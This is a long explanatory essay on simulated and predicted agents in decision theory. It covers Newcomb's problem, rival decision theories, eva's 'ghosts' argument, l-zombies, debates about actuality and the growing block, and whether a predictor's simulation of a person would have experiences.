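# Simulated and Predicted Agents: Whether They Have Experiences That Matter, and Whether You Could Be One

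## Predictors, choices and the idea that you might be the prediction

Decision theory is the study of how people ought to choose, given what they believe and want. Some of its best-known problems involve a predictor, somebody who forecasts a person's choice and acts on the forecast before the person chooses. If the predictor does this by modelling the person's reasoning closely enough, the model reasons too, and may well believe it is a real person with a real decision to make. Anyone facing such a predictor can therefore ask whether they are the person or the model, and whether the answer should change what they do.

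The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969. Radford Neal's *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (2026) sets it in a building with two rooms. In one room the predictor examines you, perhaps by measuring your brain or looking up your school grades. In the other are two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. Before you came in, the predictor forecast your choice, and she put the million in the opaque box only if she expected you to take that box alone. You know all this, you know that she is usually right, and nobody can change the contents now.

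| | She expected you to take one box | She expected you to take both |
|---|---|---|
| You take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In either column, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking one. But the predictor is usually right, so most people end up in the top left or bottom right corner, and of those two outcomes, the million is better.

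People tend to find one of these arguments obvious, but they disagree about which. After Martin Gardner described the problem in *Scientific American* in 1973, Nozick went through the first 148 letters from readers. He reported in Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974) that 89 readers would take only the opaque box and 37 would take both. The others proposed some form of cheating or thought the set-up impossible.

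### How the predictor could know

Most writers don't explain how the predictor makes its predictions. Neal thinks this is why the debate has lasted so long, and he describes two ways it could do so.

A predictor can work statistically, by sorting people into categories and looking up how often people in each category have taken one box. Neal imagines a town where the predictor is right 80 per cent of the time, and where the clue might be whether you are Norwegian or Italian, which library books you borrow, or how well you bowl. She doesn't need to model your thoughts or be very accurate. With these amounts of money, any accuracy above 50.05 per cent is enough for the two arguments to lead to different choices.

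Statistics about categories of people can't make the predictor right 9,999 times in 10,000, because some people's choices will depend on whether a particular memory happens to surface or whether their pencil breaks in the middle of a calculation. Neal argues that the predictor would have to measure your brain in great detail and then simulate you deliberating in a simulated room, faster than real life, so that the simulation finishes before you start. Such a thought simulation is far beyond present technology, and quantum physics forbids a perfect copy of your physical state. Neal says that whether a coarser copy would predict you well enough is an unanswered empirical question. He guesses that a conscious simulation quite similar to you is probably possible in principle, but that for some people it would have a significant chance of choosing differently.

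### What four decision theories recommend

Decision theorists usually describe what an agent wants with a utility function, which gives better outcomes higher numbers. A coherent agent picks the option with the highest expected utility, the average of those numbers weighted by probability. In Newcomb's problem, the usual assumption is that utility tracks only the money you take home. So the dispute is over how your choice should bear on the probabilities, or over what you are choosing.

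Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule of choosing the act with the best expected causal effects. Someone who follows it takes both boxes, because nothing they do now can change whether the opaque box contains money. Nozick illustrated this with a friend who can see into the opaque box from behind. Whatever the friend sees, she will want you to take both boxes.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule of choosing the act that would be the best news about the outcome. Someone who follows it takes one box, because learning that they had done so would mean that the predictor had very probably supplied the million.

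A related case is a problem for EDT. Suppose that smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both cancer and a craving to smoke. Smoking would then be evidence that you will get cancer, but wouldn't cause it. A naive follower of EDT would give up smoking anyway, with no benefit to their health. Nearly everyone thinks this is a mistake. Defenders of EDT reply that the craving already provides the evidence, so the act of smoking adds none. Neal suspects that people reach the right answer by thinking causally and only then use this argument to defend it.

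Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, wanted a theory on which people take one box and also smoke. Under their functional decision theory (FDT), you choose as if you were setting the output of your decision procedure wherever anything computes it. The predictor bases her forecast on a representation of that same procedure, so you in effect have a "twin" inside her mind. Yudkowsky and Soares compare you and the twin to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which must agree about 6288 + 1048. If your procedure outputs "one box", an accurate representation of it does too, and the million is there. You therefore take one box. A lesion contains no representation of your reasoning, so you may as well smoke. The theory is contested. Wolfgang Schwarz refereed the paper for a philosophy journal and published his report, *On Functional Decision Theory*, to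 explain why he thinks the theory is wrong.

Updateless reasoning goes back to Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* gives the rule as following the policy that looked best before you made your observations, where a policy is a plan for what to do in response to each possible observation. Before the predictor has examined you, being someone who takes one box looks much more profitable than being someone who takes both. So under this rule you take one box, even though nobody can now change what the boxes contain.

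### Not knowing which one you are

CDT is the only theory so far that gives a different answer. But its argument depends on your being sure that the predictor has already filled the box, and you have a reason to doubt that if she makes her prediction by simulating your thoughts.

Part of the reason concerns experience. You have experiences if there is something it is like to be you, such as tasting coffee or worrying over which box to take. Functionalism is the view that having a mind depends on the right organisation of processes, whatever they are made of, so a mind could run on silicon as well as on neurons. Neal assumes functionalism and concludes that a detailed enough simulation of you would be conscious and unable to tell its thoughts from yours.

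The rest of the reason concerns beliefs about who you are. You can know a great deal about a situation and still not know which person in it you are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* gives the philosopher John Perry's example of an amnesiac, Rudolf Lingens, who is lost in the Stanford library and reads a biography of himself without realising that it is about him. Self-locating credence is the probability you give to being a particular individual among several who share your evidence.

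The simplest case is duplication. Dr. Evil learns that somebody has made a duplicate of him, whose state of mind he cannot distinguish from his own. Elga, in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, argues that he should be equally confident that he is the duplicate and that he is the original, which with two candidates means a probability of one half each. Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, objects that the kind of principle behind Elga's view treats ignorance as though it were a known risk, and that it tends to produce contradictions in some paradoxical cases.

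Now suppose the duplicate is the predictor's simulation. It remembers walking into the building, sees two boxes, and considers the arguments for taking one or both. The predictor then fills the real box or leaves it empty, depending on what the simulation chooses. If you are the simulation, choosing one box causes the real person to receive $1 million, in the ordinary sense of "causes". If you are the real person, taking one box costs you $1,000. A follower of CDT who takes both possibilities seriously and wants the real person to do well therefore has a causal reason to take one box.

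Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, trace the idea to Scott Aaronson in 2005 and Neal in 2006, among others. They distinguish it from the similar FDT, in which you treat yourself as controlling both the prediction and the real act at once. On the simulation view, you control only one of them and don't know which. The idea seems easy to miss. Neal points out that in 1979 the philosopher David Lewis called simulation the predictive process par excellence and described someone making a replica of him to see what it would do, but gave no sign of noticing that he might be the replica.

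One could object that this is no longer Newcomb's problem, in which you choose after the predictor has filled the box. A person who might be the simulation can't be sure the box has been filled. Neal accepts that somebody might rule the case out on those grounds, but he thinks they would then have to concede that no genuine Newcomb problem has a nearly perfect predictor.

Writers differ on how detailed a prediction must be before you should wonder whether you are it. Neal raises the doubt only for a simulation good enough to be conscious. Cooper and colleagues consider a looser standard, on which you should perhaps identify with anything you expect to act exactly as you do, even if the predictor never simulates you. A writer who signs as eva gives the most permissive answer.

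### eva's argument

In *Decision Theory but also Ghosts* (2022), eva objects that an FDT agent can weigh its options only by imagining its own decision procedure returning an answer that it does not in fact return. This is like imagining a sum coming out differently, and eva thinks nobody has a coherent account of what that would involve. eva's alternative is an agent that reasons causally throughout but suspects it might be a ghost, which is meant to produce much the same behaviour. A ghost is an agent that exists only inside someone's prediction, simulation or imagination, and it may believe itself real. Its real counterpart is the person outside whom it models. A ghost need not be a detailed simulation, and eva's examples include story characters and the readers a writer imagines while writing.

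The argument runs as follows.

1. Ghosts make choices, and their choices have effects in reality. When the model of you in the predictor's mind settles on one box, the predictor puts a real million in a real box. eva counts this as normal causation that happens to pass through somebody's imagination. That ghosts can be agents at all follows, on eva's account, from any theory on which thinking is a kind of computation.

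2. Nothing you can observe, and no argument you can construct, rules out your being a ghost. eva's standard for a valid argument is that it leads you to the truth, or at least moves you towards it on average. But whatever reasoning convinces you that you are real would convince an accurate model of you just as firmly, and the model would be wrong. Suppose you have picked a secret password and never given anyone a clue to it. The ghost has a secret password too, perhaps a different one, and draws the same conclusion from knowing it. Or suppose you point to how richly detailed your experience is. A very crude model could contain a line of code that returns "yes" whenever the model checks for detail.

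3. Your utility function concerns reality. You want real outcomes to go well, so what counts is whether the consequences of a choice are real, however unreal the chooser may be. For eva this makes the question of how real you are beside the point, as long as the answer isn't literally zero. A ghost with only a sliver of reality has correspondingly enormous leverage, because its choice plays out in the world at full size.

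4. So you should choose what most benefits the real person. If you are a ghost, that means working out whose prediction you are in and acting for your real counterpart. In Newcomb's problem it means taking one box.

Readers might object to this argument in more than one way. They might ask whether ghosts have experiences at all, or only believe that they do. The belief is enough for eva's argument, but if ghosts also have experiences, how they feel may matter for its own sake. Other readers will grant that ghosts are possible but insist that they can't be ghosts themselves, because they are having experiences right now and a figment could not. eva replies that a ghost would believe the same thing about itself. Even a ghost that knew it was one would still need to know what to care about, since the million goes to somebody else and, in Neal's version, the ghost probably stops existing soon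 after it chooses.

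## Ways of not being real

Someone who suspects they are a ghost suspects that they are in some way unreal. It isn't obvious what "unreal" means here, and the answer affects whether the suspicion makes sense and what would dispel it.

In *Decision Theory but also Ghosts*, eva defines a ghost as something that has an experience but is not physically instantiated in reality, although it may experience the belief that it is. This is the reverse of an older philosophical idea, the p-zombie (short for "philosophical zombie"), which is a physical duplicate of a conscious person that has no experiences. A p-zombie talks and behaves just as the person would, and will tell you "I think, therefore I am". Philosophers disagree about whether p-zombies are possible.

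A writer called Benja introduced the l-zombie ("logical zombie") on the discussion forum LessWrong. An l-zombie is a human being who could have existed but doesn't. More exactly, it is a program that would compute that person's thoughts and their dealings with a simulated environment if anybody ran it, but nobody ever does. Benja also defines l-zombies as having no experiences, so an unrun program that turned out to be conscious would not be one. Believing in l-zombies means thinking that a computation produces no experience until something physical carries it out. This differs from believing in p-zombies, which means thinking that all the physical processes in a brain could go on without producing experience.

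| | Physically realised? | Has experiences? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary person | Yes | Yes |
| P-zombie | Yes | No |
| Ghost, as eva defines it | No | Yes |
| L-zombie | No | No |

Benja doubts that there are any l-zombies, because if the universe is infinitely large, every physically possible human brain probably turns up somewhere in it. But nobody can be certain that the universe is infinite, and Benja still finds the idea useful for asking what we learn from the fact that we exist.

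### What a ghost lacks

The ghost's row in the table has a problem. A commenter under eva's post objected that the people you imagine are exactly as physical as you are, because you and they run on the same brain and would all end if it stopped working. The same is true of the model in Newcomb's problem. It runs on the predictor's neurons or on her computer, takes time and energy, and ends if she switches the machine off. Read literally, eva's definition doesn't fit the case eva introduced it for. The simulation has a physical basis, but the room it believes it is standing in, the boxes, and its own body do not.

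So "unreal" has to mean something other than "not physical". There are at least four things it could mean:

- Nobody ever computes the agent. This is the l-zombie's situation. There may be a fact about what the program would do, but no process is doing it.
- Something computes the agent, but the agent is mistaken about its surroundings. A predictor's thought simulation is in this position. So is the philosophers' brain in a vat, which a scientist keeps alive and feeds with false sensations.
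- Somebody represents the agent without computing it. A novelist can write that a detective thought about a case for three hours without anybody doing three hours of thinking.
- The agent is possible but not actual, like an elder sister you might have had. Nobody need ever have predicted her, imagined her or written about her.

eva's own examples include story characters as well as simulations inside predictions, so they run together agents that somebody computes and agents that somebody merely represents. This matters because only something that reasons can wonder whether it is real. The novelist's detective doesn't wonder about anything, even if the novelist writes that he does. Nor does anybody deliberate inside the records of a predictor who looks up how often Norwegians take one box. A thought simulation does deliberate.

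Some of eva's readers looked at cases in between and tried to find the point at which there is no ghost. One was confident that rocks, calculators and ELIZA (a simple chatbot from the 1960s) contain no ghosts, because they run no algorithm remotely like a person's. But this reader worried about "wispy ghosts", which might turn up in anything that thinks a little like you. For example, two chimpanzees fighting over a banana reason a bit like two governments at war, so they might contain a faint ghost of the governments.

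eva's crude model, the one whose code just returns "yes" when it checks for detail, doesn't go through your reasoning. It records what your reasoning would conclude, which makes it more like the novelist's detective than like a thought simulation. eva's argument is a good deal stronger for detailed predictions than for story characters.

eva's argument needs only that ghosts hold the first-order belief about experience, the plain belief "I am having experiences", and eva is happy to suppose that they don't really have any. A ghost of that sort is physically realised and has no experiences, which moves it to the p-zombie's row. It still isn't a p-zombie, because a process in a predictor's computer is not a physical duplicate of anybody. Which row a thought simulation belongs in depends on whether a running prediction is conscious.

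### Can an unrun program be wrong about itself?

Benja meant l-zombies to make you doubt whether you are one yourself. If you were, you would still say "I have conscious experiences, so clearly I can't be an l-zombie", and you would be wrong. Several people replied that nobody could be in this position, because a program has to run to say anything, and once it runs it is no longer an l-zombie. One of them compared an l-zombie to a pocket calculator that nobody ever switches on, which certainly works but will never display the sum of 6 and 9.

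The mathematician Scott Garrabrant thought this complaint missed the point. He said that pi has a googolth digit even if nobody calculates it, and that a program likewise has an output even if nobody runs it. In this case the output is the sentence "I believe I am conscious".

The best reply came from a commenter who named the program MaybeZombie. Suppose nobody in your world ever runs MaybeZombie. Then it isn't conscious in your world. To ask what it says about itself, you have to imagine a different world in which somebody does run it, and in that world it says, correctly, that it is conscious. Its statement looks wrong only if you check it against the facts of your world instead. The comparison with pi doesn't help, because the googolth digit is the same in both worlds, but MaybeZombie says something in only one of them.

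One commenter defended Garrabrant, arguing that when analysing decision procedures it is more useful to talk about what a procedure would return, and that the objection showed at most that this needs a name other than "output". Another pointed out that statisticians have spent almost a century studying what would have happened under treatments that nobody gave. Ronald Fisher and Jerzy Neyman, for example, asked how a plot of land would have done with a different fertiliser. These are fair points, but they only show that there is a fact about what the program would say. A program that nobody ran did not make a mistake, just as a field that never got the fertiliser did not grow any extra wheat. As long as thinking requires something to carry it out, nobody who is wondering whether they are an l-zombie can be one.

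### When working out an answer counts as running the program

For a predictor, the important question is how much of you she has to run. Benja remarked that a predictor could be confident of someone's choice without running a conscious copy of them, since she might just read what they have written online. Somebody objected that if you work out what a program would output, it is hard to see in what sense you aren't running it. Suppose an examiner sends MaybeZombie typed questions to test whether its answers could pass for a person's. You work out what MaybeZombie would say to each question and send that back. Could MaybeZombie pass the test without ever running?

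Other commenters gave cases in which you can apparently know a program's output without running it. If you have seen a program turn 1 into 2, 5 into 10 and 100 into 200, you can guess that it would turn 10,000 into 20,000, without seeing its code or running it on that number. If you read the code of a function that launches nuclear missiles, you can conclude that it would launch them without launching any. You can sometimes prove that a program would never finish, which you couldn't learn by waiting for it to finish.

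The objector answered with a story about Alice and Bob. Bob says his computer has no JavaScript interpreter, the software that runs programs written in JavaScript. Alice is puzzled, because she has just clicked on a JavaScript program there and got the right result. Bob explains that his software does a "static analysis", which works out what a program would have output if it had run, without ever running it. Alice asks about a program that adds two and two. Bob says an interpreter would calculate 2 + 2, but his software only calculates what 2 + 2 would be if his computer had calculated it.

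The objector argued that Bob obviously has an interpreter, because following a program through every one of its states is doing the computation, whatever you call it. The objector added that denying this amounts to believing in something like p-zombies, since it would allow a machine that works out everything a conscious person would say without being conscious itself.

The missile case and Bob's story are compatible, though. Some analyses are far shorter than the program, such as guessing that it doubles numbers, while others go through every step. Another commenter noticed that the objector had claimed only that analysis becomes the same as running "at some point", and Benja's claim was that a predictor can stop before that point. Neal's contrast between statistics and thought simulation then becomes a matter of degree. A predictor who reads your old forum comments runs only her own rough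 model of you. If Neal is right that near-perfect accuracy requires simulating your deliberation, then a near-perfect predictor has gone well past that point and can't say, as Bob can, that she never ran it.

It is also unclear what counts as running a program. Benja admitted to having no rule for deciding when a physical system carries out a given computation, and called this a weak point of the l-zombie idea. One commenter mentioned the notorious example of a cup of hot tea, where the random motion of the molecules can be interpreted as the execution of any program. If that counted as running, every program would already have run.

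Garrabrant himself took the more radical view that l-zombies are as meaningless as p-zombies, because anything with an l-zombie's other traits would also be conscious. He thinks there is no "existence" to add to a computation. He wrote that we are all computations that would be thinking our present thoughts if run, and that "none of us are ever run". When somebody asked whether that made everyone an l-zombie, he agreed, except that Benja's definition rules out consciousness, so everyone is instead the conscious version of an l-zombie.

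On this view eva's original definition makes sense after all, because a ghost could have experiences with nothing physical behind them. But so could every other possible person, including all the versions of you who choose differently. A predictor who simulated you would give the ghost's choice an effect on what goes in the box, but she wouldn't create the ghost. The comparison with p-zombies is also weaker than Garrabrant suggests. A p-zombie is by definition physically identical to a conscious person, so it is hard to see what could make one conscious and the other not. But a running program differs physically from an unrun one, and it is natural to think that experience depends on that difference.

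### How do you know that you are actual?

Two older debates in metaphysics involve a doubt of the same form as eva's. In each, you believe you belong to a privileged group, but others outside it believe the same about themselves on the same evidence, so how do you know you aren't one of them?

One of these debates is about possibility, which philosophers often describe in terms of possible worlds. A possible world is a complete way that things could be, and only one is actual. In *Anselm and Actuality* (1970), Lewis asked how we know that we are not merely possible people in a merely possible world. No evidence could settle this, because the grass in such a world is just as green, its dollars buy just as much of its bread, and its philosophers are just as sure that they are actual.

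Lewis still thought it absurd to doubt that you are actual. He proposed that "actual" is an indexical, a word like "I", "here" or "now" whose reference depends on who says it, where and when. It refers to the speaker's own world, so anyone who says "I am actual" says something true, whichever world they are in, and you know that you are actual in the same way as you know that you are here. This doesn't make all worlds actual, any more than all times are now, but it does mean that our world is special only in being ours. Lewis thought that we should not picture it as the one solid world among "ghostly, faded, wispy" ones.

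Some philosophers hold that one world is actual absolutely. Robert Adams, one of them, held that we are as directly acquainted with our own actuality as we are with our thoughts and feelings. Lewis replied that the elder sister he never had would have had this acquaintance too, so in some other world she is misled by the same evidence that is supposed to reassure him. eva argues the same way against people who think that a secret password or a richly detailed experience proves they are real. Bricker (2014), who shares Adams's belief in absolute actuality, agrees with Lewis that it is absurd to doubt whether we are actual, and counts Lewis's argument as one of the more challenging ones against his own view.

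Lewis came to believe that other possible worlds are concrete places with people in them, a view known as modal realism, so he could say that the sister is there. Parsons (2013), in *Might I have been non-actual?*, argues that the doubt arises only if you accept a view like this. Otherwise it is like worrying that you might be a fictional character. Parsons compares possible worlds to pictures in an enormous art gallery, which is itself part of the actual world. One picture might show a man solving Sherlock Holmes's cases. It might even show itself hanging beside a plaque that reads "actualised". The picture would then be inaccurate, but nobody in the gallery would have believed the plaque.

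If people who are merely possible, or whom somebody merely represents, don't exist at all, then none of them wrongly believes they are real, and you can't be one of them. But a predictor's simulation of someone's thinking does its own reasoning, so something really does believe that it is real.

Treating "real" as Lewis treats "actual" doesn't remove the doubt about whether you are in a simulation. One of eva's readers suggested something similar, which was to drop the idea of a privileged real world and let each agent choose according to the parts of reality it cares about. If "real" works like "actual", anyone who says "I am real" is right, including ghosts. You can therefore be certain that you are real in this sense and still not know whether the predictor has already filled the box or is waiting to see what you do.

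Lewis never had this difficulty, because his worlds don't affect one another and nothing you might do depends on which of them is special in some further way. A predictor and her simulation are in the same world, and what happens in the simulation determines what she puts in the box. The simulated agent is therefore actual in Lewis's sense, but wrong about where it is.

That makes the ghost doubt more like ordinary scepticism than like a doubt about actuality. Parsons describes how Peter Forrest and others tried to turn Lewis's argument against him. They argued that many people in Lewis's worlds are the victims of demons or of scientists with vats, and asked how Lewis knows he isn't one of them. Part of Lewis's answer was that everybody has this problem, since everybody agrees that we might have been deceived. You can worry about deception, or about predictors, without believing in other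 worlds.

### How do you know that it is now?

The other debate is about time, and here the deluded people are supposed to exist in our own world. On the growing-block theory, which the philosopher C. D. Broad set out in 1923, the past and the present are real and the future is not. Reality grows as new moments come into existence, and the present is the latest of them. In Broad's version, when an event becomes past, the only change is that more events come after it.

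If so, Julius Caesar is still there in 49 BC, crossing the Rubicon and believing he is doing it in the present. He was right once, but the edge has moved on and now he is wrong. David Braddon-Mitchell used this example in 2004 to ask how we know we aren't making the same mistake. Bourne's *When am I?* (2002) had already asked the same question, using the example of Plato teaching Aristotle in 365 BC.

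On the growing block theory, the past and present exist but the future does not, so the present is the edge of reality. Merricks (2006), in *Good-Bye Growing Block*, points out that a thought is at this edge only briefly and then exists forever behind it, so any particular thought is almost certainly in the past. Heathwood (2005), in *The real price of the dead past*, says he used to like theories of this kind, until Braddon-Mitchell convinced him that they make it "almost certainly not now now". If such a theory were true, then for all anyone could tell, the edge could be in the thirty-seventh millennium and we could be far in the past.

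Bourne considers a solution modelled on Lewis's, in which "now" refers to the time at which you say it. You can't be wrong that you are at the time you are at. But you would know that just as well if the edge had moved past your time thousands of years ago, so it doesn't tell you whether you are at the edge. He thinks only two theories avoid the problem. One is presentism, on which only what is present exists, so Plato no longer exists and can't be mistaken. The other is the tenseless theory, on which all times are equally real and there is no privileged time for Plato to be wrong about. Making other times less real doesn't solve the problem. Quentin Smith holds that reality fades by degrees with distance from the present, and Bourne asks how we know that we don't have this "shady existence" ourselves.

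All of this applies fairly directly to ghosts. The counterpart of presentism is to deny that a prediction contains anybody who could be mistaken. That is plausible for statistics and novels, but much less so for a thought simulation. The counterpart of the tenseless theory is to deny that people outside predictions have any special status. eva partly agrees, holding that how real you are makes no difference to your choice, although it does matter whether the consequences are real. Since eva allows for ghosts that are only slightly real, Bourne's question to Smith applies to them too. If you don't know how real you are, being told that ghosts are less real than people won't reassure you.

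The comparison fails because more depends on whether you are inside a prediction than on whether you are at the growing edge of time. Merricks offers the growing-block theorist a more charitable reading, on which Nero, watching his gladiators, means only his own time by "the present", and so is right that he is in it. But then the growing edge has nothing to do with the present as people ordinarily understand it. To show this, Merricks invents a rival theory on which the present is ten years behind the edge, and argues that the two theories differ only in how they use the word "present". Nero's afternoon would go the same way wherever the edge was. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, only a choice made inside the prediction can put a million dollars in the box.

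The doubts also differ in how you can respond to them. Lewis, Bourne and Merricks all assume that we know we are actual or present, and they reject theories on which we wouldn't know this. You can reject the growing block because of this consequence, but if somebody builds a machine that simulates people deliberating, it will keep working however absurd you find the resulting doubt. You can still dispute whether anything in the machine has beliefs or experiences.

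### Does the doubt show that you don't know?

Russell (2015), in *Temporary Safety Hazards*, thinks the argument against the growing block is usually missing a premise. Plato's experience is just like yours, but that doesn't show that you are ignorant of being present. If you could know only what your experience guarantees, you wouldn't know that you have hands, since a brain in a vat could have the same experience. Perhaps you have evidence that the brain lacks, because you feel your hands and the brain only seems to feel hands. *What Is It Like to Be Past?* contains a similar defence of the growing block, on which the present does look different from the past and we are directly acquainted with the fact that we are in the present.

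Russell's repair uses a condition called safety, which says that you know something only if nobody could easily have believed it falsely on a basis sufficiently similar to yours. On Broad's theory, your belief that this moment is present still exists after the moment has passed, on exactly the same basis, but is then false. So the belief was unsafe, and therefore not knowledge, even while it was true.

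It is hard to say whether a ghost's belief is close in this way. The ghost and its real counterpart are separate believers, whereas Russell's argument is about a single belief that persists after it stops being true. He doesn't think brains in vats normally threaten our knowledge, because their situation is so different from ours, and one could say the same of a ghost living in a computer. But the predictor has built the ghost to follow your reasoning about this very choice.

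If the ghost's belief isn't close enough to matter, then you might know that you are real even though your ghost wrongly believes the same about itself. eva requires a valid argument to work for whoever uses it, but on Russell's approach you could know that you are real without having such an argument. That would leave a gap in eva's argument, but it wouldn't much help somebody standing in front of the boxes, because the ghost would also claim to know that it is real.

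Some growing-block theorists think the whole objection is mistaken. *Times, Locations and the Epistemic Objection* (2023) examines an argument for this view by Correia and Rosenkranz. According to *The Growing Block, the Epistemic Objection and Zombie Parrots* (2023), their version of the theory is still vulnerable if it treats people as having temporal parts (separate stages that together make up a life). This would matter because a separate Caesar-stage in 49 BC could go on being wrong by itself. But no theory about how people last through time would help with ghosts, because a ghost is separate from its real counterpart in any case.

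### Forrest's dead past

Peter Forrest's *The real but dead past* defends the growing block in another way, by holding that the past is real but lifeless, and that nobody in it is sentient. As Braddon-Mitchell describes the idea, life and consciousness are by-products of a "causal frisson" at the border between being and non-being, so they occur only at the growing edge. On this view, Caesar is still crossing the Rubicon but is no longer conscious, and if you are conscious, you must be in the present.

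Braddon-Mitchell replied that this only exchanges one doubt for another. According to special relativity, observers moving relative to each other disagree about which distant events happen at the same time. For all you know, then, the colleagues who seem to be here with you are slightly in the past and are zombies too. Forrest answered that special relativity supports the view that the future is unreal.

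Heathwood objects on other grounds. The main attraction of the growing block over presentism was its simple account of what makes statements about the past true. "Caesar was wet when he crossed the Rubicon" is true because Caesar exists in the past and is wet there. But on Forrest's view, Caesar isn't conscious there. So if "Caesar was conscious when he crossed the Rubicon" is true, something else must make it true, and Forrest will need the kind of complicated account that presentists need for everything in the past.

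In *The Napoleon Delusion Argument*, Forrest rejects one of his earlier solutions to the problem. He now thinks the only possible solution is that you can be a conscious self only if no conscious states lie in your future. Napoleon once met that condition but no longer does.

The matching reply to eva is that you have experiences and ghosts don't, so you aren't a ghost. Heathwood's objection doesn't apply to this reply, because nobody needs ghosts to make statements about history true. But if the zombie Caesar's brain is just as it was, he presumably still believes that he is conscious, and would argue from this that he is in the present. Forrest can say that you are better placed than Caesar to judge whether you are in the present only if being conscious gives you more evidence than believing that you are, and eva denies that it does.

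The reply also needs a new explanation of why the unreal people are unconscious. Forrest says that Caesar lacks experiences because the edge of reality has moved past him. That explanation can't apply to a predictor's simulation, which runs in the present and can contain as much causal activity as the predictor chooses. A functionalist will say that there is no other reason for the simulation to lack experiences if it has the right organisation.

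## Whether a prediction can contain experiences

Functionalists don't all agree on what organisation a system needs to have experiences, and most ways of predicting people reproduce very little of it. So accepting functionalism isn't enough to tell whether a prediction contains experiences; you also need to know how the predictor made it.

In *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, Pelczar orders the main views by how much a machine would need to have in common with a human brain to have a mind. Mainstream functionalists think that the processing throughout the brain matters, including everything between the neurons that receive signals from the body and the neurons that send signals back. Input-output functionalists think that only the relation between those incoming and outgoing signals matters, so they think any device that would always respond as your brain does has a mind like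 yours, whatever goes on inside it. The biological view is stricter than both and holds that only a living organism can have a mind like ours. The philosopher Ned Block, who defends it, points out that the only systems we are sure have experiences process information mainly by turning electrical signals into chemical ones and back.

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory doesn't fit neatly on this spectrum. It holds that a system is conscious to the extent that its parts physically constrain one another as a whole, beyond what they do separately. This depends on how the hardware is connected, not on which program it runs. The theory's defenders therefore think an ordinary digital computer would have almost no consciousness, even if it simulated a brain perfectly.

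### From statistics to simulation

The table lists six ways of predicting someone, roughly in order of how much of the person they reproduce. The last three columns show whether, on each view, the prediction contains any experiences besides the predictor's own.

| Method | What it reproduces | Functionalism | Biological view | Integrated information theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group statistics | How often people like you take one box | No | No | No |
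| Inference from your past remarks | Opinions you have stated | No | No | No |
| A proof about your source code | What your reasoning would conclude | Only if the proof retraces the reasoning | No | No |
| A friend's or author's mental model | A sketch of your character | Probably not | Unclear | No |
| A lookup table | Everything you would do | Mainstream: no. Input-output: yes | No | No |
| A thought simulation on a computer | Your deliberation in detail | Yes | No | No |

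The methods in the top two rows are easy to judge, because neither carries out any of your thinking. The third row applies only to agents that have source code. Whether that method can contain experiences depends, as with Bob's "static analysis", on whether the proof takes a shortcut or follows the program through every state.

In the fourth row, a human predictor uses living neurons to imagine you, so on the biological view the material is no reason to deny that the imagined person has experiences. But the view doesn't settle whether one brain can contain a second subject. According to integrated information theory, when possible conscious systems overlap, only the most integrated one is conscious. Here that would presumably be the predictor herself, not the part of her that is imagining you.

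The "no" answers in the bottom row are about computers. Neal quotes Lewis's remark that a flesh-and-blood duplicate, copied atom for atom, would be one good sort of replica for predicting him. It would have a living brain with the same connections as Lewis's, so it would have experiences on every view in the table. Someone who holds the biological view can be confident that they aren't a program, but that view doesn't rule out their being the predictor's replica.

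### Whether near-perfect accuracy requires a simulation

Neal argues that a predictor who is right with probability 0.9999 must simulate people's thoughts. The argument starts with a statistical predictor who is trying to improve. She can keep adding attributes to her records, such as your education, your blood pressure, the anatomy of your brain and eventually the strengths of individual synapses. But the more she knows about you, the less you resemble anybody else she has data on, so patterns drawn from other people become less useful. Neal thinks she can make full use of such detail only if she understands how brains work and calculates what yours will do. She also has to simulate the room, including whether a pencil lead breaks.

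Neal claims that *some* people would be unpredictable without a simulation, and it doesn't take many of them to make the predictor too inaccurate. Suppose she can tell most people's choices from their known opinions and tosses a coin for everyone else. About half of the coin tosses will be wrong, so to be right 9,999 times in 10,000, she can toss the coin for at most one person in 5,000. More people than that are probably undecided when they enter the building, so she will need a better method for them.

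But the predictor doesn't have to simulate everybody. If someone has spent thirty years publishing arguments for taking both boxes, she may be able to predict their choice from the publications. Neal stipulates that people are free to reconsider in the room, so even this person might change their mind, but a few such changes wouldn't reduce her accuracy much. So the argument shows that a nearly perfect predictor simulates somebody, but not that she simulated you, unless you know that she treats everyone alike.

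In a world that obeyed classical physics, she could in principle simulate you by measuring the position and velocity of every molecule in your body, without disturbing you, and calculating what happens next. In quantum physics, it is the wave function that evolves predictably, and by the no-cloning theorem, nobody can duplicate a wave function without disturbing the original. A perfect simulation might also require a room perfectly isolated from the rest of the world, which may be impossible too. Neal's argument requires only a coarser copy that chooses as you do, but whether such a copy is possible is an open question.

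A predictor who can't measure you precisely might run several simulations with small random differences and predict that you'll do what most of them do. If each simulation is good enough to be conscious, this creates several conscious beings where a more precise predictor would have created one.

Artificial agents on digital computers are a different case, because engineers design these computers so that their contents can be copied exactly. A predictor could put a duplicate of the agent in the same artificial environment, run it on a faster machine, and get a perfect prediction. Neal sets this case aside because Newcomb's problem is about how humans should choose, and because it is unclear whether the agent and its exact duplicate are two conscious beings or one. If they are two, then a computer that performs every operation twice to catch hardware errors might also contain two. If they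 are one, it is odd that very slightly changing some colours in the duplicate's room should create another. Neal doesn't decide, and wonders whether the answer matters. It matters somewhat here, because if there is only one being, a perfect prediction adds no experiences to those the agent would have anyway.

The arguments so far concern whether the predictor needs a simulation. The claim that the simulation would be conscious depends on functionalism, which Neal doesn't argue for. He needs only the mainstream version, because a simulation of thought copies the brain's internal processes as well as its output. He accepts that others might think the simulation would be a zombie, and suggests that they treat it like a prediction from group statistics.

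Low accuracy doesn't show that a prediction contains no experiences. Neal mentions that an excellent simulation could be followed by a careless assistant who makes mistakes when filling the boxes. The predictor's record would then be poor, but on Neal's assumptions the simulated people would be no less conscious.

### Reaching the same decision by other means

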